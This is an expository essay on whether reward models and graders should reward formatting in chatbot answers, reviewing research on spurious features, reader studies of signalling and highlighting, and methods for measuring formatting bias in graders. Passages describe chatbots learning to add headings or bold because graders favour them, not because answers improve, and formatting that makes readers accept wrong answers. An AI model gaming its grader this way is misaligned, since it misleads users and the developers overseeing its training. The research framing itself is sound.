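**A condolence letter in bullets.** Suppose a user asks for a condolence letter and gets three bullets, one each for the writer's sympathy, the dead woman's kindness, and an offer of help. The bullets are easy to scan, but a condolence letter isn't meant to be scanned, and the recipient may well find them cold. Asking for a letter implicitly means asking for connected prose, so the bullets fail the task. The same bullets would have been a good answer if the user had asked for things to mention in a condolence letter.

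No fixed bonus or penalty for formatting gets all six cases right. A list improves the recipe but makes the letter worse. A grader that always rewards lists will therefore misjudge the letter, one that always penalizes them will misjudge the recipe, and one that ignores formatting will misjudge both.

### When formatting carries content

Removing formatting often changes the content, unlike in the cases so far. Numbers imply an order, for example. If a recipe says to boil the pasta and make the sauce in the meantime, and a chatbot turns this into steps 1 and 2, a cook who follows the numbers will start the sauce when the pasta is already done. Numbers can also suggest a ranking, so a reader of the numbered exercise benefits might conclude that heart health matters more than mood. The plain sentence gives less reason to think so.

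A table suggests completeness: the laptop comparison implies that someone looked up all three features for all three laptops. A writer who couldn't find one laptop's battery life can leave it out of a paragraph without anyone noticing, but in a table the gap is obvious. This is useful if the writer leaves the cell blank and harmful if they make up a figure to fill it. Tables also leave little room for conditions. A tick under "free repairs" may stand for "free repairs in the first year, if you post the laptop back at your own expense".

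Other kinds of formatting imply smaller claims. An indented bullet implies that its point belongs under the one above, bold implies that a phrase matters more than the words around it, and a code block implies that the reader can copy the text as is.

A grader who prefers the numbered version may therefore be responding to information that the plain version lacks. If the items have a real order that the prose left vague, the numbered answer is more informative and deserves a better grade. If they have no order, the numbering introduces a small error by implying one. Researchers who build matched pairs to isolate the effect of formatting need to check for both cases.

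### What "spurious" means

Researchers who object to rewarding formatting often call it a spurious feature, and the word has several meanings. In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other, so that it comes from chance or from a third thing that affects both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how 287 machine learning papers use the word. Only 12 of them (4%) relied on causation. The others judged a correlation by what it does in practice, and Bell and Wang sort their reasons into four groups, which overlap because a paper could give more than one:

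| A correlation is spurious if it... | Papers |
|---|---|
| fails to hold on new data | 126 (44%) |
| is irrelevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| does harm | 80 (28%) |
| is one that a person wouldn't use | 53 (18%) |

One of their examples is a system meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It had learned to use a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, because the token's position varied between hospitals and so did the rate of pneumonia. This correlation is spurious in every sense. The token doesn't cause pneumonia, it won't help at a hospital that places it differently, it has nothing to do with lungs, a doctor wouldn't use it, and relying on it could hurt patients. Formatting is harder to judge because it can be spurious in some of these senses but not others.

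In the causal sense, only clues and decoration are spurious, because formatting that is part of the task or helps the reader does make the answer better. Bell and Wang point out that a non-causal correlation can still be useful, as with tides and moonlight. The moon's phase affects both, so someone could predict the tides fairly well from how bright the nights are. A clue works the same way because the writer's competence affects both the formatting and the quality of the answer. The tide predictions would fail if someone lit the night with a floodlight, which has no effect on the tides. Training a chatbot to use headings is a bit like installing the floodlight, because it can add headings without making the chatbot more competent.

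If "spurious" means "unstable across tasks", the most common sense in the papers, then aids are spurious too, since numbered steps help with recipes but not with condolence letters. This definition is incomplete because, as Bell and Wang note, researchers rarely specify which new situations a correlation has to hold in. No correlation holds in all of them, so requiring that would make every correlation spurious. The link between numbered steps and quality might still be stable across recipes, and a grader that handled only recipes could rely on it.

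Relevance depends on what the grade is for. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph of a man holding up a tench, a kind of fish, from a collection where every picture gets a single label. The picture is labeled "tench", and the available labels don't include "angler", so only the fish is relevant. Formatting is likewise irrelevant if the only available grades are "true" and "false".

Relying on a correlation can do harm even when the correlation is causal, stable and relevant on average. Bell and Wang observe that online abuse often mentions minority groups, but a filter that relies on this will remove innocent posts that mention them. Likewise, headings and bold might help most chatbot users but annoy those whose software displays the formatting marks as asterisks and hash signs.

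Human voters also favour lists, so a reward model that prefers them matches human judgments. If a spurious feature is one that a person wouldn't use to judge an answer, the preference for lists isn't spurious.

The claim that formatting is a spurious feature can therefore be true in one sense and false in another for the same list. The numbered steps in the recipe improve its quality and are relevant to the cook, but their value is unstable across tasks. Evidence that lists don't help with every question establishes this instability, but it doesn't show that a grader is wrong to reward the list in the recipe.

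### A causal model with formatting in the wrong column

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, give one of the clearest statements of the view that formatting is spurious. They divide the attributes of an answer into two columns. Causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, determine how good the answer is. Spurious attributes, such as length and formatting, go with people's choices in the training data without determining quality. If Q is the question, A the answer and C(Q, A) its causal attributes, the true reward is

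R\* = f(Q, C(Q, A)).

Formatting doesn't appear in the formula. Someone who already knows the question and the causal attributes learns nothing more about an answer's quality from whether it has a list.

In the notation of their theoretical appendix, a causal attribute depends on both the question and the answer, while a spurious one, written S(A), depends only on the answer. For example, a reader needs to see the question to judge whether an answer is relevant, but not to check whether it contains a list.

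They use this model to create extra training data for a reward model. For each question, a large language model lists five attributes that matter and rewrites existing answers to be better or worse on one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. To make it rely less on spurious attributes, the researchers also pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. These ties train a reward model that favors bullet points not to reward them when the content is irrelevant to the question.

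The method improved accuracy on general tests. With one base model, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and from 60.0% to 72.7% on a version with superficial changes to the questions and answers. These results cover many kinds of change at once, so they can't be used to isolate the effect on formatting. Training on the ties also discourages the reward model from rewarding bullets only when the answer is irrelevant. The bullets in the condolence letter are relevant to the question, and the problem is that a condolence letter shouldn't be bulleted.

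The researchers class formatting as spurious, but their own examples sometimes treat it as part of quality. In one, a user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The language model that names the attributes gives "Format" a weight of 0.15 out of 1, behind accuracy, completeness and clarity but ahead of conciseness. It then makes a worse version of the answer by turning the table into running text, so that the reward model learns to rank that version lower. This is sensible because the user asked for a table.

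In another example, the user wants a plumbing diagram described "in natural language". The better answer describes the pipes in prose, and the worse one just lists the fixtures on each floor. The list itself makes the answer worse, because a user who asks for natural language has a reason to object to it. Srivastava and colleagues, however, call the list a spurious attribute that might mislead a reward model.

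In one experiment, they also tell the LLM judge to focus on content over matters such as formatting, "unless these directly impact the clarity or usefulness" of what the user wanted. This exception covers all formatting that aids the reader.

### A list that suits the question

The feature "contains a list" fits neither column because it depends only on the answer, like a spurious feature, but affects the answer's quality, like a causal one. Whether a list makes the answer better or worse depends on the question.

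The obvious repair is to replace "contains a list" with "has a layout that suits this question". Let L be 1 if the answer has a list and −1 if it doesn't. Let N be 1 if the question calls for a list and −1 if it calls for prose. Then

F = L × N

is 1 when the layout suits the question and −1 when it doesn't. A recipe in numbered steps scores 1 × 1 = 1, and a condolence letter in bullets scores 1 × −1 = −1. F depends on the question and the answer together, so it belongs among the causal attributes. The formula for the true reward also survives. Once a grader knows the question and F, being told that there is a list adds nothing, because the grader could have worked it out.

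The repair has a cost, however. For any given question, adding or removing a list now always changes F, so two answers that differ only in having a list are never equally good. A developer who labels them a tie to teach the reward model to ignore lists is giving it false information. (Real questions are less clear-cut, and for many of them a list may make no difference. A tie is then correct.)

The theory behind the method also stops applying. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, training on answers that differ in one causal attribute lets a reward model recover what matters, with an error that hardly depends on the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that changing a causal attribute doesn't change the spurious ones. Improving F breaks this assumption, because the only way to fix an unsuitable layout is to add or remove the list. They acknowledge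 that in practice changing either kind of attribute can change the other.

The mix of questions in the training data then matters a great deal. If 90% of them call for a list, "has a list" and "has a suitable layout" agree 90% of the time, and a reward model can do well by learning "has a list", which is simpler. If half call for a list, having one doesn't predict whether the layout is suitable, so the reward model has to take the question into account.

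This last case shows how misleading correlations can be. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates the problem with restaurant reviews. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" will correlate with praise, even though replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't make a review less favourable. Conversely, "isn't" may be equally common in good and bad reviews, yet changing "the pizza is delicious" to "the pizza isn't delicious" reverses the verdict. Similarly, when half the questions call for lists, a researcher who looked only at the overall correlation would find no link between lists and quality, although the list matters in every answer. Eisenstein concludes that defining spuriousness meaningfully requires knowledge of the subject, which for formatting means knowing when it helps readers.

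In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) describe such features by their necessity and sufficiency. A feature's necessity is the probability that removing it from an example would change the label, and its sufficiency is the probability that adding it to an example without it would produce the label. The director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for a favourable verdict. A list that the user requested is often necessary for a good answer but far from sufficient, since adding one to a bad answer rarely makes it good.

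Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 minus its sufficiency. By that definition, a requested list is highly spurious, but so is almost every other feature of language, because context can nearly always change a feature's effect. They admit that the definition may be too strict. Their more useful result is the distinction between features a model should ignore and features it should use together with others.

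Joshi and colleagues tested the difference between irrelevant features and necessary but insufficient ones on a task where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their irrelevant feature was two exclamation marks, planted so that 90% of the examples with them had the same label. Their necessary but insufficient feature was the number of words the two sentences share. Shared words are evidence that one sentence follows from the other, but "the actor paid the doctor" doesn't follow from "the doctor paid the actor". The researchers then removed each feature from the model's internal representation of the text. Removing the exclamation marks barely changed accuracy, while removing word overlap greatly reduced it on the difficult examples. They explain that the model needs word overlap as an ingredient of more complex features. A reward model may need to detect lists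 for the same reason, because it can't assess whether a list suits the question without first detecting the list.

### Criteria written for each question

Another way to make a grader consider the question is to have it decide what matters before it gives a score. In *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024), a language model first writes criteria for the particular question, such as depth of explanation or logical flow. It then scores each answer on every criterion and takes a weighted sum of the scores.

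The motivating example is a student who asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe for an essay. A chatbot that has learned to associate bullet points with thoroughness replies with a superficial outline, which looks systematic but lacks the analysis the student needs. A grader whose criteria include "depth of analysis" has a reason to mark the outline down. For a recipe, the criteria might include "easy to follow while cooking", which would give the grader a reason to reward numbered steps. Using such criteria is close to grading "a layout that suits the question", but nobody has to specify in advance which questions call for a list.

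Gupta and colleagues support the approach with two theorems, but Eisenstein's example shows a weakness in their definition of a spurious criterion. They call a criterion spurious if its covariance with the true reward is close to zero across all questions and answers. When half the questions call for a list, "contains a list" meets this definition exactly, even though it makes every answer better or worse. They first prove that, under their assumptions, a scoring formula has a smaller error when all its criteria are relevant than when some are spurious. But this gives a developer no way to distinguish a feature that never matters from one whose benefits and harms cancel out.

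Under the second theorem, every fixed set of criteria has some possible true reward that no weighted sum of the criteria can predict at all. This is only a mild warning about fixed rubrics, because the theorem does not establish that this reward resembles what readers want. Gupta and colleagues present the theorems as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of their use in practice. Their framework also lets a criterion depend on the question as well as the answer, so a fixed rubric could include "the formatting suits the question" and apply it to every answer.

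The results are encouraging but modest. On the harder chat comparisons in RewardBench, GPT-4o chose the better answer 82.4% of the time with these criteria, against 80.4% as an ordinary LLM judge. GPT-4 did slightly worse with them, at 78.0% against 79.9%. Writing the criteria in a separate step generally worked better than writing and applying them together. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to consistency, since every answer to a question is then judged by the same criteria. The separate step should also matter for formatting, because a grader that writes its criteria while looking at a well-formatted answer can easily decide that the question calls for clear structure. However, none of these tests measured formatting separately.

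The approach also depends on how well the model chooses the criteria. If it includes "clear structure" for every question, it in effect restores the fixed bonus for headings and lists. Gupta and colleagues also warn that the criteria can change between runs, because the model generates them partly at random. The same bulleted condolence letter could lose marks for coldness in one run and gain them for clarity in another.

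## What formatting does for readers

A grader has to know what a layout does for the reader to decide whether it suits a question. The recipe and laptop table examples relied on the common-sense idea that structure helps. Educational psychologists have tested claims like this since at least 1970, and have mostly found that showing a text's structure helps students learn from it. Much less research deals with people who just want an answer from a chatbot, and some of it suggests that formatting can make a wrong answer more convincing.

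### Four benefits that can come apart

Formatting might lead a reader to like a text more, read it faster, understand it better, or judge more accurately whether it is true. Suppose a table comparing three laptops contains an invented battery life. A shopper may like the table, find the figure within seconds and understand it, then buy the wrong laptop because they believed it. Another shopper may dislike a long paragraph about the same laptops and read it slowly, but notice the words "according to the manufacturer" and check the figure elsewhere.

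An arena vote for the table doesn't show which of these benefits, if any, the voter gained, so each benefit needs its own evidence.

### How headings and bold could help

Psychologists call the use of headings, bold and similar cues signalling. A signal shows what matters in a text, or how its parts fit together, without adding content. *Using commonly-available technologies to create online multimedia lessons* (Cavanagh and Kiersch, 2022) also counts outlines and pointer words such as "first", "second" and "third" as signals. A writer can therefore signal in plain prose, and a well-connected paragraph may help readers in some of the ways a list would.

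Cognitive load theory provides the usual explanation of why signals help. People can hold only about four items in mind at once while working on them. A hard subject unavoidably uses some of this capacity. Presentation can add avoidable load, as when a reader has to search a solid page of text for the main point. A heading or bold phrase reduces that searching, which leaves more capacity for the subject.

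This should help more when the reader has to consider more ideas together. Noetel, Griffith and colleagues (2022), in *Multimedia Design for Learning*, contrast learning foreign flags with learning how the lymphatic system works. A student can learn the flags one at a time, but has to relate the spleen, the lymph nodes and the bone marrow to one another. The three benefits of exercise are like the flags, because a reader can take in "stronger bones" without thinking about mood. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect numbering them to improve understanding. The laptop comparison is more like the lymphatic system, because the shopper has to weigh nine figures against one another.

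This explanation has some direct support. In *The more total cognitive load is reduced by cues, the better retention*, Xie, Wang and colleagues pooled many experiments and found that the more the cues reduced the load on learners, the more they improved learning. But this is a correlation across experiments, so something else about the more effective cues could explain it.

### How much signals help students

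*A meta-analysis of how signaling affects learning with media* (Schneider, Beege and colleagues, 2018) is the largest meta-analysis of signalling. It combined 103 studies with 12,201 participants, most of them university students in laboratories. *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (Clearing House Unterricht, 2018), a German review for teachers, reports the results. Each effect (g) is the difference, in standard deviations, between the average student with signals and the average student without them.

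| Outcome | Effect of signals (g) |
|---|---|
| Retention (recalling what the material says) | 0.53 higher |
| Transfer (using it on a new problem) | 0.33 higher |
| Cognitive load | 0.25 lower |
| Motivation | 0.13 higher |
| Time spent learning | 0.30 longer |

An effect of 0.53 means about 70% of students with signals remembered more than the average student without them. For transfer, which is closer to what most people mean by understanding, the figure is about 62%.

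The meta-analysis reports separate results for structural cues in text, such as headings and bold, which are the results most relevant to chatbots. These cues had an effect of 0.71 on retention, from 57 comparisons, and 0.35 on transfer, from only nine. This is good evidence that headings and bold help students remember a text, but there is less evidence that they help students apply it.

Students also spent longer on material with signals, so these results don't show that formatting speeds up reading. Some of the learning gain may come from the extra time. But signals made almost no difference in mathematics, which Schneider and colleagues put down to its abstract content and small amount of text, and making part of a picture flash seemed to do harm.

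Other meta-analyses found smaller effects. Noetel and colleagues reviewed 29 reviews of multimedia teaching, including five about signalling. The four not by Schneider and colleagues put the effect on learning at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, after conversion to a common scale. The reviews cover different mixes of text, pictures and video, so their estimates needn't agree, but about a third of a standard deviation seems a safer general estimate than a half.

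*Is it not too redundant?* (Désiron, Endres and Schneider, 2026), a study of video tutorials, gives a still lower figure, citing Noetel and colleagues for a small pooled effect of signalling, below 0.2. But Noetel and colleagues rank signalling among the design principles with the largest benefits for learning, and describe its effect as moderate to large. The lower figure may refer to cognitive load, on which Xie and colleagues found an effect of only 0.11. If it refers to learning, it is hard to reconcile with the five meta-analyses it is based on.

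Headings may also help by dividing a long text into parts that readers can take one at a time. Noetel and colleagues treat this as a separate principle and give subheadings as one example. In a meta-analysis of 56 studies, dividing up learning material improved retention and transfer, with effect sizes of 0.32 and 0.36. Most chatbot answers are too short to gain much from this, but a long report could.

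### Which readers benefit

If signals work by reducing avoidable load, they should help most when a text is hard to read for other reasons. *The effect of signaling in dependence on the extraneous cognitive load* (Beege, Nebel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 138 university students. They all read the same 1,340-word text about tsunamis, half in Arial and half in Mistral, a handwriting-style font that had come last for readability in a pretest of 22 fonts. Half of each group saw the key facts and concepts highlighted in red. The highlighting covered nearly a quarter of the text.

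After 25 minutes of unrelated tasks, the students took a test. As the theory predicts, those who had read the marked text understood it better and reported less avoidable load. They scored higher on the transfer questions, by about 1.3 points out of 23 with the clear font and 1.4 with the bad one. Their retention was no better, which Beege and colleagues think may be because the basic facts were easy to remember anyway. Marking helped no more with the bad font than with the clear one, so signals can be worth adding even to text that is already easy to read.

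Studies disagree about whether signals help beginners more than knowledgeable readers. The theory predicts that they do. Noetel and colleagues give the example of labels on a picture of the brain, which help a junior doctor but may distract a senior one. In *Data for meta-analysis*, Richter describes a 2016 meta-analysis of 27 studies, written with Katharina Scheiter and Alexander Eitel, that fits this prediction. The correlation between signals and learning was 0.19 for people who knew little about the subject and −0.08 for people who knew a lot.

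Schneider and colleagues found no such pattern. The effect on retention was 0.42 for people with little prior knowledge and 0.67 for people with more, and the effect on transfer tended the same way. Clearing House Unterricht takes this as evidence against the idea that beginners benefit most. In the tsunami experiment, the marking also helped only students who already knew something about the subject.

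The two meta-analyses may both be right, because they cover different signals. Richter, Scheiter and Eitel looked only at signals that link a text to a picture, such as printing a word and the matching part of a diagram in the same colour. An expert can make that link unaided. Schneider and colleagues also included headings and bold in text, which an expert can use to skip to the part they need. However, Schneider and colleagues set the threshold for high prior knowledge at only half marks on a test beforehand, so few of the people above it may have been experts. Their finding about headings and bold is more relevant to chatbots, and it gives no reason to reserve formatting for beginners.

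Signals can also attract attention without improving comprehension. In *Cross-Representational Signaling and Cohesion Support Inferential Comprehension of Text–Picture Documents* (Désiron, Bétrancourt and de Vries, 2021), 91 school students read an illustrated text about river sailing. Those whose version had signals linking the words to the pictures did better on questions that required connecting neighbouring sentences. When 47 university students read the material, the signals made them look at the pictures more, but they understood it no better.

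### Experiments closer to a chatbot's answer

Most of this research involves pictures, animations or lessons. Shi, Tang and Yin (2020), in *Construction of Cognitive Maps to Improve Reading Performance by Text Signaling*, studied informational texts, which are closer to a chatbot's answer. They gave 75 students three texts of 1,200 to 1,300 words, on the origin of civilisation, energy and food additives. About half read on paper and half on a screen. Each student read one text without signals, one with key concepts in bold and key sentences underlined, and one with a chart of its main points at the end.

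After each text, the students answered eight questions about its content and said where four pieces of information had appeared in it. They did better on both tests when the text had signals. With the plain text, students who read on paper did better than those who read on a screen, but the signals closed that gap. On a screen, bold and underlining helped comprehension more than the chart did. This is the best evidence here that the kind of formatting chatbots use can help people understand a text on a screen.

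However, this evidence is about well-placed formatting. Two experienced tutors had read the texts and decided which concepts and sentences mattered. A chatbot that has learned to add bold because graders like it may bold any part of the text.

*Visual Embellishments are Potential Distractions in Double-Column Reading* (2026) tested people's comprehension by having them read passages with and without visual embellishments and answer three questions about each. The embellishments had no significant effect on comprehension, whether the passage contained a lot of data or only a little. In passages with little data, readers preferred the plain version, which they found less distracting and easier to understand. In passages with a lot of data, some people read faster with the embellishments and others more slowly.

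Too much emphasis could also cancel the benefit. Désiron, Endres and Schneider describe an earlier experiment with text and pictures that compared four amounts of signalling, from none to a lot. People learned best with a low to medium amount, but the versions with more signalling also used stronger kinds, moving from bold to bright highlighting. When Désiron and colleagues tested five amounts of visual signalling in a Photoshop tutorial video, learning kept improving as the amount increased. On the curve 2f − f², the first experiment seems to have gone past the peak and the second seems not to have reached it. The peak evidently depends on the material, so no single amount of bold can be right for every answer.

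None of these experiments compares a list with a paragraph. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to how the structure of AI answers, including the choice between bullets and paragraphs, affects readers. Some recent experiments use bullets as the baseline for testing something else. *Graphionale* (2026) compared diagrams of an AI model's reasoning with a written version of the same content, which had headings and bullets because chatbots' answers now usually have them. A comparison like this can't show whether bullets are better than prose.

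Experiments on new formats also tend to change several things at once. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) turned an AI model's reasoning on mathematics problems into interactive formats, one of which divides the text into highlighted segments. It also added a short summary of the problem and ways to trace each variable. If people catch more errors with these formats, the highlighting may be only part of the reason.

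### What doesn't carry over from the classroom

Students read a text to remember it, and in the experiments on tsunamis and informational texts they could not look back at it during the test. Most chatbot users can reread the answer when they need it. Someone who asks which bus goes to the airport needs the number only until they catch the bus, so a format that makes it more memorable does little for them. The transfer results are more relevant to someone who asks a chatbot for an explanation, because that person wants to use what they read.

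Chatbot answers are often much shorter than teaching material. The typical answer in PRISM is so short that formatting can spare readers little unnecessary effort.

Chatbot users also read at their own pace. Noetel and colleagues found that good design generally matters less when learners control the pace, since they can slow down or reread. This may apply less to signals. In Schneider and colleagues' data, signals improved retention by 0.53 when learners set the pace and by 0.57 when the lesson's pace was fixed.

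A more serious difference is that teaching material is normally accurate, so signals that highlight its main claims highlight true ones, whereas a chatbot can put a false claim in bold. Learning experiments of this kind can't measure how that affects readers, because they always count remembering the bold claim as a success.

Finally, these experiments don't compare formatting with other ways to improve an answer. A grader has to decide whether a formatted answer is better than a plain one with one more useful fact, and an improvement of a third of a standard deviation on a test isn't enough to decide that.

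### Reading faster without understanding more

People can prefer a format that is faster to use but gives them no better understanding. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to work out why several AI models had answered a question differently. Participants had to find the main step behind the majority's answer and the step where two answers diverged. They saw the models' reasoning as a diagram of the best-supported steps, a tally of the models' votes or a transcript of a debate between the models.

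| Format | Correct | Median time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram | 82% | 3.4 minutes |
| Vote tally | 82% | 5.1 minutes |
| Debate transcript | 79% | 4.4 minutes |

The differences in accuracy weren't significant, but people were faster with the diagram, and 14 of the 18 said they would prefer it in future. If the results hold up, the diagram deserves a higher grade for saving time and the same grade for comprehension. But with so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in comprehension. The formats also differed in content, so layout may not be the only reason people were faster with the diagram.

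### Judging whether an answer is true

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested how highlighting affects people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Highlighted Chain of Thought (HoT) prompts a language model to mark the key facts in a question and mark them again where it uses them in its answer. The reader sees matching coloured highlights, which should make it easier to check the answer against the question.

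The researchers collected 120 highlighted answers to arithmetic and reading comprehension questions, half of them right and half wrong. They then made a second set by removing the highlights, so the two sets differed only in formatting. Each of 63 students saw ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had up to two minutes to decide whether each one was correct.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
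|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.26 seconds | 62.38 seconds |
| Accuracy when the answer was right | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Accuracy when the answer was wrong | 54.83% | 72.21% |

With highlights, people decided about 15 seconds faster and recognised right answers slightly more often, but they caught only about 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% without highlights. Highlighting made people more willing to accept any answer, and the increase was about three times as large for wrong answers as for right ones.

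Results varied a lot between people. If the two groups were about the same size and the reported standard deviations describe differences between participants, the 17-point drop on wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors. The 6-point gain on right answers is less than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The evidence for harm is therefore stronger than the evidence for benefit, though both come from one small experiment.

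Half the answers in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment were right. They point out that real AI answers are right more often than that, and estimate that highlights would improve people's accuracy overall. Their figures imply that this holds when more than about 75% of the answers are right. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 answers are right. With highlights, people would accept about 760 of the right answers instead of 709, but they would accept 45 of the 100 wrong ones instead of 28.

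Highlighting leads people to reject 51 fewer right answers but accept 17 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one, highlighting does more harm than good, even though it raises accuracy. Highlights might be reasonable for settling a pub argument, but probably not for checking the dose of a medicine.

These highlights marked facts from the question, a more specific purpose than most bold type has in a chatbot's answer. They may have been persuasive because they looked like evidence that the model had checked its work. Ordinary bold may be less persuasive for that reason, or it may be just as persuasive without helping readers check the answer. Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which good highlighting saved people time and effort and poor highlighting made them less accurate.

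People find it hard to spot errors in AI answers whatever the formatting. Friedman and colleagues asked 24 people to judge 15 AI explanations of critical thinking questions, seven of which had an error planted in the conclusion. They estimated from a statistical model that people's accuracy was 71% to 81% for correct explanations and only 25% to 54% for wrong ones, depending on length. People did best with medium-length explanations. The experiment varied length, so it isn't evidence about formatting, but it suggests that people already tend to accept what an AI model tells them. Formatting that makes them more accepting makes this problem worse.

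### When a text merely feels clear

Readers don't always know how well they have understood a text. In the experiment on tsunamis, students predicted what percentage of the test questions they would get right. Those who had read the clear font predicted about 57% on average, and those who had read the bad font about 45%, but their actual scores didn't differ significantly. Beege and colleagues also found some relation between predictions and scores among students with the bad font, but no statistically significant relation among those with the clear font.

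Beege and colleagues think the bad font made students monitor their understanding more carefully. The students found the font frustrating and learned no more from it, so the result is not a reason for chatbots to use bad fonts. It does suggest that easy text can make readers overestimate how much they know.

The experiment on fonts makes felt understanding a plausible risk of formatting, but the results don't show that headings and bold have this effect. Red marking, the one kind of formatting the researchers tested, reduced the load on readers but had no significant effect on their confidence.

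Presentation can also influence what people think of the text itself. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), researchers varied how AI-written text appeared on the screen, including how fast. This affected people's opinion of the text's quality, although the researchers had predicted it wouldn't. A medium speed was the most comfortable on average, but fast readers found slow text hard to concentrate on and slow readers found fast text overwhelming. This comfort benefited readers, but it was poor evidence of the quality of the writing.

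### Which benefits justify a reward

Formatting deserves a reward if it improves the outcome the grade is meant to measure, and that outcome depends on the reader's task. For someone looking up a departure time, it is how quickly they find the right one. For someone learning how vaccines work, it is whether they can explain or apply the idea afterwards, and the research on signals gives good reason to reward well-chosen headings and bold in longer explanations. For someone deciding whether to trust an answer, formatting should help them accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

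Speed is worth rewarding only if accuracy doesn't suffer. The diagram in the experiment by Parulekar and colleagues seems to have made readers faster without making them less accurate, though the sample was small. A grader who measured only time would also have rewarded the highlights in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, even though people with highlights judged wrong answers faster but misjudged them more often.

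There is a reasonable case for rewarding what readers like. Readers know their own needs better than a grader does, and they may give up on an answer they find unpleasant to read. Their preferences can also reflect real benefits. Slow readers disliked fast text because they couldn't keep up with it, and readers preferred plain versions of passages with little data, for which embellishments did not improve comprehension. Enjoyment can also be one of the goals in itself.

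How much readers like formatting can't be used to measure its other benefits, though, because readers can feel how easy a text is to read much more directly than they can detect a mistake in it. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people usually choose the structured version when two answers have matching content. That choice is good evidence that they like structure, weaker evidence that they understand the structured answer better, and no evidence about whether they would notice an error in it. A person who quickly accepts a well-formatted wrong answer may be satisfied and vote for it.

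A developer who wants to know whether formatting helps people judge answers has to show them some wrong answers, with and without the formatting, and count how many they catch. Collecting more votes wouldn't settle the question, since every voter could be satisfied for the same bad reason.

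## How to tell whether a grader values formatting too much

To measure how a list affects a grader's score, a developer has to compare answers that are otherwise the same, as in a matched pair. Simply comparing the average scores of answers with and without lists would be hard to interpret, because answers with lists also tend to differ in length, subject and quality.

### Building a matched pair

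The grader can be tested by having it score two versions of an answer, the original and a language model's rewrite of it as a list. This is the obvious way to make a matched pair, but language models change other things even when instructed to change only the format.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, used film reviews to show that rewriting a text to change one feature can change another and distort the comparison. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel and had a reward model score them. A reward model can be expected to penalize typos but not an opening vowel. One review full of typos scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Anyone comparing the two versions would conclude that the opening vowel had lowered the score by 2 points, when the typos had caused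 the difference.

The solution is to rewrite the answer twice. GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to begin with a vowel again, and the review still scored −5.6. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so the zero difference between their scores reflects only the first letter.

The same method works for lists. Suppose a grader adds 0.2 to an answer's score for having a list, and any rewrite by the language model also tidies the wording, which adds another 0.5.

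| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, plain | 2.0 |
| First rewrite, as a list | 2.7 |
| Second rewrite, plain again | 2.5 |

Comparing the list with the original gives 0.7, most of which comes from the tidying. Comparing it with the second rewrite gives the correct 0.2. In symbols, if R is the grader's score, y is a plain answer and Re(y, list) is y rewritten as a list, then

effect of the list = R(Re(y, list)) − R(Re(Re(y, list), plain)).

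If the original answer already has a list, the language model removes it and then puts it back. The measured effect of adding a list can differ from that of removing one, since an answer that already had a list was probably better suited to one. Reber and colleagues therefore advise researchers to consider which effect they want to measure.

Double rewriting provably gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of the feature being tested. The first assumption is doubtful for lists. A language model that breaks a paragraph into bullets may drop words like "because" and "although". When it turns the bullets back into a paragraph, it has only the bullets to work from, so the new paragraph may lack connections that a good prose writer would have included. A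 grader's preference for the list would still show how it responds to the layout, but the test would miss one drawback of writing in lists.

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) tests LLM judges by putting a bullet in front of an otherwise identical answer, and notes that the measured preference depends on the answer's length. Results from one-line answers may therefore not apply to longer ones.

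### Skew and miscalibration

With a set of matched pairs, a researcher can count how often the grader prefers the formatted version and how often it disagrees with people. Let gᵢ be 1 if the grader prefers the formatted version of pair i and 0 otherwise, and let hᵢ be the same for the majority of the people who judged that pair. For N pairs,

skew rate = (1/N) Σ gᵢ

miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ |gᵢ − hᵢ|.

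Two graders can have the same skew rate but very different miscalibration rates. Suppose people judge ten matched pairs. They prefer the list in eight, including two recipes, and the plain version in the other two, both condolence letters.

| | People | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs 1–2 (recipes) | List | List | Plain | List |
| Pairs 3–8 (other questions) | List | List | List | List |
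| Pairs 9–10 (letters) | Plain | Plain | List | List |
| Skew rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Miscalibration rate | | 0% | 40% | 20% |

Graders A and B both choose lists exactly as often as people do, but B chooses them for the letters and rejects them for the recipes. Grader C always chooses the list, so its skew rate is too high, but it disagrees with people half as often as B does. A researcher who reported only skew rates would rank B equal to A and above C.

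If a grader's skew rate differs from people's, the two must disagree on some pairs. For example, if the grader chooses lists in 100% of pairs and people choose them in 80%, they disagree on at least 20% of pairs. Even if their skew rates are equal, they may still disagree on individual pairs.

### A preference that people share

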